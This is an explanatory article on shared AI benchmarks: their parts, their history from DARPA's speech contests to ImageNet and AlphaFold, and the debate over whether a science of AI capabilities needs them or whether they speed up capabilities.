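# Shared benchmarks in AI: whether science needs them and whether they speed up capabilities

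## What a shared benchmark is and why people disagree about building them

In artificial intelligence (AI) research, a benchmark is a fixed test that many groups run on their own systems to compare results. Benchmarks exist for recognising objects in photographs, answering science questions, solving hard mathematics problems and breaking into computer systems. When a company releases a new AI model, it usually publishes a table comparing the model's benchmark scores with those of its competitors. Investors, journalists and governments treat these tables as evidence of how fast the field is moving.

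People who worry about advanced AI disagree over whether to build more of these tests. Some think nobody can study AI systems' capabilities scientifically without them. Others argue that a good test also gives developers a target and a quick way to measure their progress toward it, so it may lead to dangerous systems sooner.

### The parts of a benchmark

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) break a benchmark into four parts: a task (which they call a learning problem), a standard dataset divided into a training set and a test set, a scoring rule, and a public ranking. Their example is MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits, where the task is to name the digit. The most common version has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, according to Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook chapter *Datasets*. The score is the share of test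 images a system names correctly. Yann LeCun, one of the dataset's creators, kept the ranking on his personal website for several years.

A leaderboard is a public ranking of systems by score. The test set is the group of examples that developers keep apart from training and use only for scoring. Developers can use the training set however they like, but the benchmark depends on their not training on the test set. If they could, a program would get a perfect score just by memorising the 10,000 labels of the test images.

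In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) define a benchmark as a dataset and a scoring rule that a community of researchers has adopted as a common framework for comparing methods. One group can publish a test, but it becomes a shared benchmark only once many others report results on the same task, data and scoring rule. The definition also allows for benchmarks that provide test data but no training data. This is now the usual form for language models, the text-predicting systems behind chatbots, because their developers have already trained them on a large part of the internet.

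Some organisers use a stricter arrangement called the common task method, which the US defence research agency DARPA adopted in the 1980s. They publish the training data, hide the test set, and have a neutral party score every entry automatically.

### An invented example

Suppose a university group wants to know how well AI systems read bus timetables. It writes 1,000 questions, publishes 800 with answers as a training set, and keeps the other 200, chosen at random, on its own computer. Developers send in their systems. A script runs each system on the 200 held-back questions and gives one point for each reply that matches the answer key.

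Here are four of the test questions and the replies from a system named Alder. All four are about one stop, where buses leave at 7:40 (weekdays only), 8:10, 8:50 and 9:30 (not on Sundays).

| Question | Answer key | Alder's reply | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is Tuesday. When does the first bus after 7:30 leave? | 7:40 | 7:40 | 1 |
| It is Saturday. When does the first bus after 7:30 leave? | 8:10 | 7:40 | 0 |
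| It is Sunday. How many buses leave between 8:00 and 10:00? | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| It is Monday. How many minutes separate the second bus and the third? | 40 | 40 | 1 |

Alder answers 164 of the 200 questions in the test set correctly, and the group enters its score of 82 per cent on the leaderboard.

| Place | System | Correct | Score | 95 per cent margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Alder | 164 of 200 | 82% | ±5.3 points |
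| 2 | Birch | 158 of 200 | 79% | ±5.6 points |
| 3 | Cedar | 121 of 200 | 60.5% | ±6.8 points |

How much is Alder's first place worth? Freiesleben and Zezulka treat a benchmark as a measuring instrument, and like any instrument it gives a reading that may differ from the quantity of interest. The reading here is an average over the questions that the group happened to draw:

error = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

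In this formula, xᵢ is a question, yᵢ is the right answer, f(xᵢ) is the system's reply, and n is the number of questions. The loss ℓ is 0 if the reply matches the right answer and 1 if it doesn't. Alder's error is 36/200, or 0.18. This measured error is used to estimate the expected error, which is the average over every question of this kind that the group could have drawn. The estimate is good if the test questions had no influence on the system, are independent random draws from a single population, and are numerous enough.

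With only 200 questions, the usual 95 per cent margin of error around Alder's score is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 200), or about 5.3 percentage points, and Alder leads Birch by three. The group can be confident that both systems beat Cedar, but it can't say much about which of the two is better, even though the leaderboard ranks Alder above Birch. With 5,000 questions, the margin on Alder's score would shrink to about 1.1 points.

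### What the score leaves open

It is hard to guarantee that test questions had no influence on a language model. Suppose somebody posts the 200 timetable questions on a forum, and a developer collects them in its next sweep of the web. The model's training data then contains test questions or answers, which researchers call contamination. The new model scores higher, but the group cannot tell from the score alone whether the model has become better at timetables or has memorized these particular answers. Moritz Hardt, in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, compares the problem to an exam for which a weaker student has crammed and a better one has not. The comparison also covers a milder case, in which the model has trained on many similar questions but not the real ones.

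A benchmark can also become saturated, meaning that new systems all score too close to the maximum for the leaderboard to separate them. This happens if, for example, every new system gets 198 or 199 of the 200 questions right. MNIST was saturated long ago, and Freiesleben and Zezulka put the accuracy of current methods on it at about 99.87 per cent.

A more awkward problem is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property that people say it measures. The 82 per cent score measures performance on questions like the ones in the timetable test. If Alder's developer announces that the system can plan journeys, the score is only weak evidence, since a traveller also has to deal with late buses and missed connections. It doesn't support the broader claim that Alder can "reason about time". Raji and colleagues object when researchers make this kind of leap and treat a finite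 and fairly arbitrary collection of data as a measure of "visual understanding" or "language understanding" in general.

A benchmark score can also understate a system's capability, which is what the system can do when somebody runs it in a way that brings out its best performance. The university group asked Alder each question once and took the first reply. Alder scored 82 per cent, but it might have scored 91 per cent if it could write out its working and consult a calendar. Evaluators can rarely be sure that they have found the best way to run a system, so, contamination aside, a benchmark score is better evidence that a system can do something than that it cannot.

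### Shared tests and public tests

A capability evaluation is any test of what a system can do, and many are done without a benchmark. For example, a bus company's engineers carry out a capability evaluation if they spend a week trying Alder on the company's own timetables and keep the results private. The company learns something from the test, but nobody else can learn from the results or check them.

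In a 2025 request for proposals, Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on the risks of advanced AI, distinguished evaluations from benchmarks. It used "evaluation" to mean the complete process of measuring a model, including the test conditions, grading and reporting, and "benchmark" to mean a standardised set of tasks for repeated use. It added that benchmarks "need not be fully public".

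A benchmark can be shared while its test data stay private, as in an evaluation run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *AITE Overview*, organisations submit their models, NIST runs them on data that it does not release, and it posts every result with the name of the organisation that submitted the model. Developers therefore cannot train on the test items. In one task, the model is given part of a measurement from a quantum dot device, a tiny semiconductor structure that can hold single electrons, and must estimate the probabilities that the image shows two dots, one dot or none. The test has 641 items. NIST's *AITE Test Results* lists an example model with a mean squared error of 0.27 (lower is better) and a 95 per cent interval from 0.24 to 0.30. Anyone can compare a later model with that figure.

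### The case for shared measurement

Supporters of building benchmarks argue that researchers need shared measurements to compare AI systems, check one another's results and settle disputes about what the systems can do.

Without the timetable benchmark, Alder's developer might report 82 per cent on timetables from large cities, and Birch's developer 79 per cent on rural ones. A reader could not tell whether the difference in scores came from the systems or the timetables. Face recognition once had this problem. Raji and colleagues quote NIST's account of the years before the field had a common database, when "there was no method to make informed comparisons among various algorithms".

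Results are also harder to trust when a developer chooses the test, because the developer can pick one that makes the system look good. Barocas and colleagues observe that results on a prominent benchmark protect a researcher from the suspicion of having picked data to suit the algorithm. Rivals can also run a shared test themselves, which is how scientists ordinarily catch errors.

Some experts expect AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to soon outperform human professionals at almost everything, while others expect modest effects in a few areas. Open Philanthropy argues that these disagreements often underlie disputes about risk. It also describes a way to cooperate without resolving them, the if-then commitment, in which a developer promises to take some step, such as pausing the training of more powerful models, if its systems reach a stated level of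 capability. Such a promise is of little use if the developer and its critics cannot agree on whether a model has reached that level.

This is an argument for shared measurement, and benchmarks are only one way to measure. Someone can accept that a science of AI needs comparison and still doubt that it needs leaderboards. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, a January 2026 notice requesting comments on draft guidance, treats automated benchmarks as one type of evaluation that cannot meet every objective.

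### A measure is also a target

Others argue that a benchmark everyone uses is also a goal for everyone, so it can speed up progress on the capability it measures.

Few developers had thought about bus timetables before the university group published its test, but now their competitors are on its leaderboard. An engineer changes something in the model, runs it on some of the 800 public questions, keeps the change if the score goes up, and tries again. Researchers call this hill climbing, and it works much better when the score comes back quickly. Kenneth Church, whom Barocas and colleagues quote, recalled that speech researchers who had objected to twice-yearly official tests began testing themselves every hour. A high score also attracts money. If Alder reaches 99 per cent, a transport company may want to buy it, and an investor may want to fund its successor.

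Developers can also train on the scoring itself. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model attempt a task many times and adjusts the model to make the rewarded attempts more likely. The timetable script already scores every reply. If a developer connects it to a program that generates millions of new timetables and uses the score as the reward, the result is a training environment, which is a task with an automatic checker that supplies the reward. The developer has copied only the form of the task, and the 200 test questions are still secret, so this isn't cheating.

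Hardt, in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems essay, counts the effect on progress as a point in favour of benchmarks. He writes that competition on leaderboards has been the main way machine learning advances. Someone who fears that powerful AI will arrive before anyone knows how to control it will read the same claim as a warning. This worry is called acceleration risk, the chance that a benchmark makes powerful AI arrive sooner than it otherwise would. A benchmark for automating AI research, one of the tests Open Philanthropy has asked researchers to build, plausibly poses much more of this risk than a benchmark on bus timetables, which poses very little.

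### Where the two arguments meet

A person can believe both that science needs shared measurement and that developers will chase a shared score. The first is a claim about knowledge and the second is about how people behave under competition, so both can be true of the same test. Open Philanthropy first invited proposals for benchmarks of AI agents in November 2023. In a later request, it asked for both harder tests of dangerous capabilities and guidance on how to avoid turning dangerous capabilities into optimisation targets.

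Improving the benchmark does not remove the difficulty and may make it worse. If the timetable test has poor construct validity, Alder's developer can spend a year climbing the leaderboard and end up with a system that is good at the test and little else. Outsiders learn little from the scores, and the system's real capability hardly improves, though a high score may still attract investment. If the test has good construct validity, the scores are informative, and the work of raising them also improves the system's real capability.

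For someone who accepts both arguments, whether to build a benchmark depends on the particular benchmark. As a crude rule, building it makes sense if V > m × h, where V is the value of what people learn from it and do as a result, m is how many months sooner it makes powerful AI arrive, and h is the harm from each month of earlier arrival. None of the three is easy to estimate.

The size of m depends heavily on what developers would have done anyway. A company with an equally good private test gains little speed from a public one, but outsiders get their first view of what its systems can do. m also depends on what limits progress. Another test changes little if the limit is computing power, but a well-made one could help a lot if developers lack a reliable way to check success at some kind of work. V depends on whether anybody acts on the scores. An accurate measurement is of very little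 use to a government that would impose no rule, or a company that would delay no release, whatever the result. h depends on how well people would use the extra time, and those who expect great benefits from AI may think h is negative.

Organisers can try to lower m without losing much of V. Keeping the test data secret, as NIST does, stops developers from training on the questions, but they can still write similar questions and train on those, because the task description and scoring rule are public. The description alone probably helps developers much more on some tasks than on others.

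## How shared tests became the standard method of AI research

US government funders made scoring systems on hidden test data a routine part of AI research in the late 1980s, mainly because they could not tell which of their projects were working. For the thirty years before that, most AI researchers had worked without shared tests.

Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, divide the field's history into three eras around this change. In the era of symbolic AI, which lasted until 1987, most researchers tried to build intelligence out of hand-written rules and logic. The benchmarking era ran from 1987 to 2011. In the deep learning era, from 2012 to 2021, large neural networks, which learn from examples by adjusting many internal numbers, displaced most other methods. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people, read archives, and tracked publications on five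 families of methods across about 90,000 papers from 14 leading venues. The papers date from 1993 to 2018, so for the period before benchmarks Koch and Peterson rely on documents and on the recollections of former students, since many of the leading figures had died.

### AI research before shared tests

The founders of AI disagreed about what intelligence was, and so about what would count as progress. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, at Carnegie Mellon, wanted programs to solve problems the way people do. John McCarthy, at Stanford, wanted them to reason by formal logic. Marvin Minsky, at MIT, expected intelligence to emerge from many limited modules working together, while Frank Rosenblatt, at Cornell, trained networks loosely modelled on brain cells. Researchers picked their own demonstrations, often small puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi or arranging simulated toy blocks on a table.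 Programs that solved these rarely worked on larger problems, because the number of possibilities to search grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

Researchers did not have to attempt their rivals' problems, so no one's approach could be shown to be worse. Koch and Peterson quote Minsky's verdict on McCarthy's programme: "If he wins it will be nice, but he can't." The field had no agreed test that could have proved Minsky right or wrong.

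DARPA, AI's main funder, asked for little in return. It gave MIT $2.2 million in 1963, and for decades after that it gave two or three million a year to leading researchers at MIT, Stanford and Carnegie Mellon. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work, and the researchers kept a "code of silence" about each other's failures. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, managers judged the work by the "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness" at presentations.

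### Translation and speech research lose their funding

Machine translation came under scrutiny first. The Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Central Intelligence Agency had funded research on it for about a decade (Hutchins 1996). In April 1964 the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) to review the field. ALPAC's chairman was John Pierce, a senior research executive at Bell Laboratories who had supervised the team that developed the transistor.

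ALPAC's *Language and Machines* (1966) concluded that no computer had translated general scientific text without human help, and that none was about to. Nelson (1967), writing in *Science*, counted only a few US institutions with translation projects, among them the University of Texas, Georgetown University and the CIA. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, some US funding continued, but the NSF paid the subject no further attention until 1985. The common claim that ALPAC ended US funding altogether is therefore a slight exaggeration.

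Pierce criticized speech recognition research in a 1969 letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*. He compared the field's appeal to funders with the appeal of schemes for turning water into gasoline. His more serious complaint was that researchers built elaborate systems that did very little or failed for obscure reasons, and nobody learned anything definite from the failure. He called the work "an experience, not an experiment". He also thought that a machine could not take general dictation unless it had a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, and that engineers should therefore wait for the science.

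In *Fred Jelinek*, an obituary of the IBM speech researcher, Liberman (2010) judges that this letter did even more damage than the ALPAC report. Most US companies and universities either left speech recognition or retreated to very small problems, such as identifying which word from a short list one known speaker had said.

### DARPA's speech contests

Jelinek's group at IBM was an exception. It worked on general dictation from 1972 and compared its algorithms on fixed training and test sets, scoring them automatically. Liberman, a linguist, argues that this answered Pierce's complaint about experiments. Running two algorithms on the same recordings under the same scoring rule gives a definite result, even if nobody has a theory of why one did better.

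Accounts differ on who brought the idea of shared tests to DARPA. Liberman credits Charles Wayne, who started a new speech programme there in 1986. Koch and Peterson credit Allen Sears, a programme manager who proposed a contest in 1985 when he had only a small budget, and say Wayne organised the first one in 1987. In both accounts, the agency wanted to guard against another round of inflated promises. Under the rules Koch and Peterson describe, research groups competed to transcribe recordings that were new to their systems. The group with the most accurate system won the grant, and every group had to share its methods.

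Two systems took part in 1987. Raj Reddy's team at Carnegie Mellon entered one built from hand-written rules. BBN Technologies, a research company, entered a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that learns from recorded speech which words most likely produced a given sound. The statistical model won narrowly, to general surprise. The following year DARPA invited five more teams, and the statistical approach clearly beat the rule-based one.

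Hidden Markov models had existed since the 1960s, but computers had been too slow, and digital recordings too scarce, to train them well. Linguists had dismissed them as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's. Faster computers and more recordings, rather than the contest, made the method work, but the contest produced a result that the method's critics found hard to dismiss.

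The score was crude. TIMIT, one of the programme's first datasets, contains about five hours of speech from 630 people reading ten sentences each. One sentence is "She had your dark suit in greasy wash water all year." A system that gets ten of those eleven words right has a word accuracy of 91 per cent, whether it missed "in" or "suit". Researchers knew that the measure ignored meaning, but they used it because it let them settle arguments that years of debate had not.

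This arrangement let DARPA see at once what its money had bought. DARPA also chose the problems, divided them into tasks small enough to measure, and had company laboratories compete with universities. Liberman thinks the most important benefit to funders was a record of gradual progress, which officials could use to defend steady funding during the decades before the technology had a popular product. Ready-made tasks and data also made it easier for newcomers to enter the field, though many researchers complained at first that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten.

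The rest of language research was slower to adopt shared tests. *Workshop on the Evaluation of Natural Language Processing Systems* (1989), the report of a December 1988 meeting, found little agreement on training or test sets. Even groups that measured their systems often compared them only with their own earlier versions. DARPA later applied its method to finding documents, extracting facts from text, summarising and, eventually, machine translation.

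By 2010 Liberman could describe speech recognition and translation as workable for many purposes, thanks to a very large number of small improvements rather than a major breakthrough. According to a summary by AAAI, an association of AI researchers, a later article by Liberman and Wayne credits the common task method along with clear objectives, long-term funding, growing collections of data and much faster computers. These all arrived over the same years, so it is hard to say how much the tests contributed. Wayne also ran the programme, so he is not a disinterested source. Still, the history counts against Pierce's view that engineers had to wait for the science. The contests gave speech researchers proper experiments, and the systems improved without a theory of language comparable to what a native speaker knows.

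### The parts of the common task framework

The statistician David Donoho gave the best-known description of the method, which he called the common task framework. His essay *50 Years of Data Science*, based on a 2015 lecture, lists as its parts a public training dataset, enrolled competitors and a scoring referee.

The training dataset lists the measurements and correct label for each example. Because everyone starts from the same examples, a competitor can't win merely by having collected better ones, as long as the rules forbid outside data. Publishing the dataset also makes it easy to take part. Otherwise, as *ML scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) describes, a researcher looking for a better algorithm has to gather papers, go to workshops, ask experts for suggestions, and then rebuild each promising algorithm to run on their own data. Even after rebuilding an algorithm, the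 researcher lacks its inventors' expertise in using it well.

Shared tests benefit from having enrolled competitors, who all try to find a rule for predicting the labels from the training data. A laboratory that runs its own comparison will probably tune its own method more carefully than its rivals' methods. In a contest, each method has a team that understands it and wants it to win.

The referee runs each team's prediction rule on the hidden test data, so no team marks its own work. Hiding the data is not quite enough, though, because every score the referee announces reveals a little about the test set. The film rental company Netflix faced this problem between 2006 and 2009, when it offered a million dollars for better predictions of its customers' film ratings. It received 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams, according to *Datasets*. Netflix had held back about three million ratings.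 It used half of them for a running leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner, so a team would gain nothing from tuning its entry to the leaderboard.

Biologists have run an even safer kind of test since 1994. CASP, a contest in predicting the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, uses proteins whose shapes laboratories have only just worked out and not yet published, so no entrant can have trained on the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold, a system from the AI company DeepMind, reached a median accuracy score of 92.4 out of 100 in the contest, close to the accuracy of laboratory experiments.

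Renaissance Philanthropy's *Common task method* quotes Donoho's claim that the fields where machine learning has succeeded are essentially those that have applied the common task framework systematically. Speech, translation and protein structure fit this pattern. But a common task needs plenty of data and an answer that a computer can check, and both make a problem easier for machine learning, so we would expect some of the pattern even if the contests had contributed nothing. Renaissance Philanthropy also has an interest in the claim, because it offers to set up common task programmes for donors.

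Koch and Peterson point out that AlphaFold solved the prediction task without bringing biologists any closer to understanding how a protein folds.

### Datasets that anyone could download

David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine (UCI), showed that researchers could get much of the benefit of DARPA's contests without an organiser, a budget or invitations. He collected datasets for machine learning experiments and in 1987 put them on a server where anyone could copy them. *Datasets* quotes Pat Langley, an early leader of the field, recalling that many researchers quickly adopted the UCI repository. It was easy to use, and it let them compare their results with earlier ones on the same tasks.

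The most popular dataset in the repository gives four measurements for each of 150 iris flowers, 50 from each of three species, and the task is to name a flower's species from its measurements. The botanist Edgar Anderson gathered most of the flowers in a single day. Tens of thousands of researchers have used the data, mostly because they want real measurements that everyone else has used too, and few of them care about irises. In another popular dataset, taken from the 1994 US census, the task is to predict whether each of nearly 50,000 people earned more than $50,000 a year.

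This arrangement was looser than Donoho's, because nobody enrolled and there was no referee. Researchers who downloaded the files had all the labels, including the test labels, and reported their own scores, so comparisons depended on each user's care and honesty. But a student anywhere could test an idea in an afternoon against results others had published years earlier.

During the 1990s and 2000s, the use of shared tests spread through the field, and conferences began to host their own contests. Koch and Peterson report that a top benchmark score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as a condition for publishing in the leading venues. A top score was not enough on its own, because reviewers still asked about efficiency, simplicity and mathematical guarantees.

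Several kinds of method did well in this period. On the MNIST leaderboard for handwritten digits in February 1999, the best neural network misread 0.7 per cent of the test images. A support vector machine, which separates categories by drawing the widest possible boundary between them, misread 0.8 per cent. A simpler method, which looked for the most similar training images, misread 1.1 per cent. With scores this close, researchers could reasonably choose a method because it was easy to explain or had an attractive theory.

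### ImageNet

ImageNet, a much larger dataset of photographs sorted under English nouns, ended that balance. Its creators took the images from search engines and the photo-sharing site Flickr, then paid people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online market for small tasks, to check whether each picture matched its noun. About 49,000 workers in 167 countries took part over several years. The first release had about 5,000 categories with an average of 600 images each, and by late 2011 ImageNet had about 32,000.

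The benchmark that made ImageNet famous used only part of this collection. From 2010 to 2017, its organisers ran an annual contest, the ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge, whose main task was to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Oddly, 118 of these were dog breeds, partly because researchers at the time wanted to make progress on telling apart many very similar things.

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won the ImageNet contest with an error rate more than ten percentage points below that of any competitor. Its design was close to that of LeNet, which Yann LeCun had built in 1989, and differed mainly in size. AlexNet had 60 million adjustable numbers, compared with about 10,000 in LeNet. Its builders could train a network that large because they ran it on graphics chips made for video games. Koch and Peterson find that publications on neural networks rose sharply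 in 2013, while work on other families of methods stayed flat. They attribute this narrowing partly to benchmarking itself.

The two benchmarks led researchers to rather different conclusions about neural networks. Neural networks and support vector machines scored about the same on handwritten digits, and *Datasets* gives this as one reason interest in neural networks faded in the 1990s. The advantage of large networks became obvious only on a larger and more varied dataset. Researchers who had relied on the earlier leaderboards to predict which method had the better future would have been misled.

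ImageNet was also useful as training data for tasks beyond the contest. Engineers took networks trained on the contest images and adapted them to tasks for which they had less data, such as captioning pictures. This practice, called pre-training, soon became more important for text than it had been for images.

### After language models

According to Koch and Peterson, two developments at Google made the change possible. In 2013, researchers there showed that a network could learn useful patterns from unlabeled text by predicting words. In 2017, other researchers there introduced the transformer, a network design that relates every word in a passage to every other. Developers could now train one model on as much text as they could collect, then adapt it to particular tasks.

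The main competition no longer relies on a public training set, the first item on Donoho's list. Companies gather their own data and treat it as a commercial asset. Ken Harper, a vice president at the Microsoft subsidiary Nuance, told Koch and Peterson that everyone used the same modelling technology and that the difference was in the data. The same shift happened in speech recognition, where *Datasets* observes that no major open benchmark is now enough to train a system that matches the commercial ones.

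As a result, modern leaderboards are less useful than DARPA's tests for comparing methods. In 1987 the organisers could conclude that a statistical method transcribed speech better than a rule-based one. When one company's language model outscores another's today, outsiders usually can't tell whether the cause is the algorithm, the data or the amount of computing power. The score is still informative for someone who mainly wants to know what the finished system can do.

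The systems are also far more general. BBN's 1987 entry only transcribed speech, while developers now test a single language model on mathematics, programming, biology and much more. Koch and Peterson doubt that carefully built tests, each with one measure of success, can keep up with models this broad. They describe an alternative in which members of the public type any request they like, see answers from two models and pick the better one. A formula used to rate chess players then turns the wins and losses into a ranking. The ranking covers whatever people ask, but nobody knows what the voters were judging or how well qualified they were to judge it.

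Companies have become the main competitors because they have the data and can afford the computing. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent more than 6 billion dollars on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta alone spent at least 20 billion. Kenneth Church, who had directed language research at the Chinese company Baidu, told Koch and Peterson that "NIST no longer matters." DARPA had required participants in its competitions to share their methods, but OpenAI stopped releasing full papers and code for its models after GPT-3 in 2020, as it began to sell access to them. Meta, by contrast, released a language model called Llama in February 2023, which let academics work with a model close to the best available again. Few academics could have afforded to train one, though. Koch and Peterson cite an estimate that training the largest version of Llama's successor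 cost one to two million dollars.

Companies often run the public tests on their own models and publish the results themselves, without an independent referee. The older kind of contest continues in more specialised research. SemEval, a long-running series of shared tasks on the meaning of language, ran more than 12 tasks on the contest platform Codabench in 2025, and entrants made over 20,000 submissions.

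## Whether science of AI capabilities requires shared benchmarks

DARPA's contests settled arguments about speech recognition that years of debate had not. Some supporters of benchmarks conclude from this history that nobody can study the capabilities of AI systems scientifically without shared tests. They argue that science needs claims that other people can check, and that other people can check a claim about what an AI system can do only with a test that both sides accept.

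That conclusion is about agreed tests, and a shared benchmark is only one kind. To show that science needs shared benchmarks, a supporter must also argue that no looser agreement would be enough. Most of the disagreement is about this second claim.

"Requires" is also ambiguous. It could mean that benchmarks are necessary for a science of capabilities, that enough good benchmarks would be sufficient for one, or only that they are helpful. Evidence that benchmarks are insufficient doesn't show that they are unnecessary, though people often argue as if it did.

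### Which claims need an agreed test

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but "check" can mean two things. In *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence*, Nguyen distinguishes repeating a result from repeating the conclusion drawn from it. A second group repeats the result if it runs the invented system Alder on the same 200 timetable questions and gets about 82 per cent again. It repeats the conclusion if it writes new questions about another country's buses and still finds that Alder beats Cedar.

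Shared datasets make it unusually easy to repeat an experiment in AI, because anyone can copy the code, data and model. But the results often don't hold in a different setting. Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, reports that researchers often change their view of which algorithm is best when they change or widen the experimental setting. Even repeating an experiment is less reliable than it looks, since two implementations of the same learning algorithm can perform quite differently.

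The second premise is true of some claims about capability and false of others. Suppose Alder's developer says that Alder can plan a journey with three changes. A sceptic can pick such a journey, ask Alder for a plan and compare it with the operators' timetables. The developer and the sceptic have to agree on what a correct plan looks like, but they don't need a dataset or a leaderboard. Similarly, mathematicians can check a computer's proof by reading it.

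To check a claim that Alder gets such journeys right nine times in ten, the sceptic also needs a sample of journeys and a rule for scoring them. Checking whether Alder plans better than Birch requires testing both systems on the same journeys under the same conditions, but one group could do that once, on a private test, and publish the details. A standing benchmark becomes hard to avoid only when many groups want to compare systems over several years without rerunning each other's systems. Much of what people want to know about AI, including how fast it is improving, depends on these longer-term comparisons.

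### The iron rule

Moritz Hardt gives the best-known account of how benchmarks make machine learning a science. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, he describes a field with almost no rules of method, in which researchers may do anything with the training data as long as they rank the resulting models on the test data. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the institute's page about his department's work, calls the benchmark the only mechanism that moderates what the community does. In a talk on their own research into benchmarks, Freiesleben and Zezulka summarize Hardt's "iron rule of machine learning" as "Whatever works, judged by benchmark results."

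Hardt's phrase echoes one coined by the philosopher Michael Strevens. In *The Knowledge Machine*, Strevens (2020) asks why modern science arrived so late. Ancient thinkers had plenty of good hypotheses. By the fall of the Western Roman Empire, people had proposed almost every possible arrangement of the earth, the sun and the planets, including the right one, but it took another thousand years for people to agree on it.

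Strevens's answer is the "iron rule of explanation", which requires scientists to argue with each other using only empirical evidence. They can still think what they like in private, and the rule doesn't specify how to interpret the evidence. But because only evidence can win an argument, scientists make tedious measurements they would otherwise avoid, and over time the results distinguish the true theory from those that are merely plausible.

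AI research before 1987, which had no agreed test, fits his description of natural philosophy rather well. Benchmarks gave researchers something to argue with.

Still, Strevens's rule is much broader than Hardt's because it allows any empirical evidence, so accepting it gives no particular reason to think that benchmarks are necessary. Strevens also warns against defining science by one of its tools, such as controlled experiments, which cosmologists and evolutionary biologists make little use of, or advanced mathematics, which the discoverers of genetics managed without. Defining a science of AI by its leaderboards looks like the same mistake.

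Hardt doesn't claim that researchers had to work this way either. He calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" and says that their success is more an observation in hindsight than a scientific lesson. Researchers have sometimes broken the rule. In 2014 a group introduced generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and a second tries to tell them from real ones. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the inventors did not claim their images were better than those from existing methods. One reviewer thought the work "may not yet be quite strong enough" for the conference, but the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

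### The protein-folding contest

Biology offers better evidence that a shared test can be indispensable. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, and working out the shape in a laboratory is slow. In CASP, entrants receive the sequence of a protein whose shape is still unpublished and send back a predicted position for each part of the chain. Assessors then lay the prediction over the laboratory's structure and compute a score:

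GDT = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids that lie within one ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of their measured position, P₂ the percentage within two ångströms, and so on. If a prediction puts 70 per cent of the amino acids within one ångström, 90 per cent within two, 98 per cent within four and all of them within eight, it scores 89.5. AlphaFold's median score of 92.4 in 2020 was therefore based on physical distances, which biologists could relate to the errors of their own instruments.

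In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind won a Nobel Prize for this work, which Freiesleben and Zezulka describe as the first for benchmark-driven research.

Biologists would probably have believed in AlphaFold without the CASP contest, but more slowly. CASP kept the answers hidden and gave the field a record of earlier entries on similar tests, so everyone could see how large the jump was. But a laboratory with an unpublished structure could have checked an AlphaFold prediction against it, and after a few hundred such checks the claim would have been hard to deny. CASP made it quick and easy to compare rival methods, but it doesn't show that biologists needed a shared benchmark to learn how well AlphaFold worked.

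Some of AlphaFold's ingredients came from people who weren't competing at protein prediction. Lotfi and colleagues trace its design to research on machine translation, where computational linguists and machine learning researchers developed the attention mechanism, which lets a network relate each word in a sentence to the others. The team that built AlphaFold's winning version adapted this mechanism to amino acids.

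### Knowledge gained without leaderboards

Researchers have also learned a good deal about AI systems with no public ranking at all. Scaling laws, formulas that predict how a model improves as its developers make it bigger, are the most influential example. A language model gives a probability to every word that might come next in a text. Its loss is low when it gives high probabilities to the words that really do come next:

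loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(wᵢ)

In this formula, n is the number of words and p(wᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the correct word. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in four would have a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39.

Suppose a laboratory trains three models with 1, 10 and 100 units of computing power and measures losses of 3.80, 3.40 and 3.08. One curve that passes through all three points is

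L(C) = 1.8 + 2.0 × C^(−0.097)

where C is the computing power. Each tenfold increase in C removes a fifth of the remaining gap between the loss and 1.8, a floor that no amount of computing removes. For a model trained with 10,000 units, the curve predicts a loss of 2.62. If the laboratory trains that model and measures 2.9, the law is wrong. This is an ordinary scientific prediction, and no competitor has to take part. In practice, as Hardt describes, the laws cover the amount of data and the number of adjustable values in the model as well as the computing power.

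The laboratory still relied on a fixed measure, since it computed every loss with the same formula on the same kind of text. If another laboratory uses different text or splits words into pieces differently, its losses cannot be compared directly with the first laboratory's. A more serious problem is that loss does not measure capability. A predicted loss of 2.62 does not show whether the model will be able to read a bus timetable. Somebody has to test models on tasks to find out which losses go with which abilities. Nguyen adds that such regularities usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity measured on the ground also accounts for the orbit of the Moon.

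Other researchers look inside the model. Kenneth Li and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small network on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or explaining the rules. They then trained a second, simpler program that could read the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity to flip a piece, the network switched to moves that would be legal on the altered board. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the same kind of network stores the squares in a simpler form than Li's group had thought, as "mine" and "theirs" instead of black and white.

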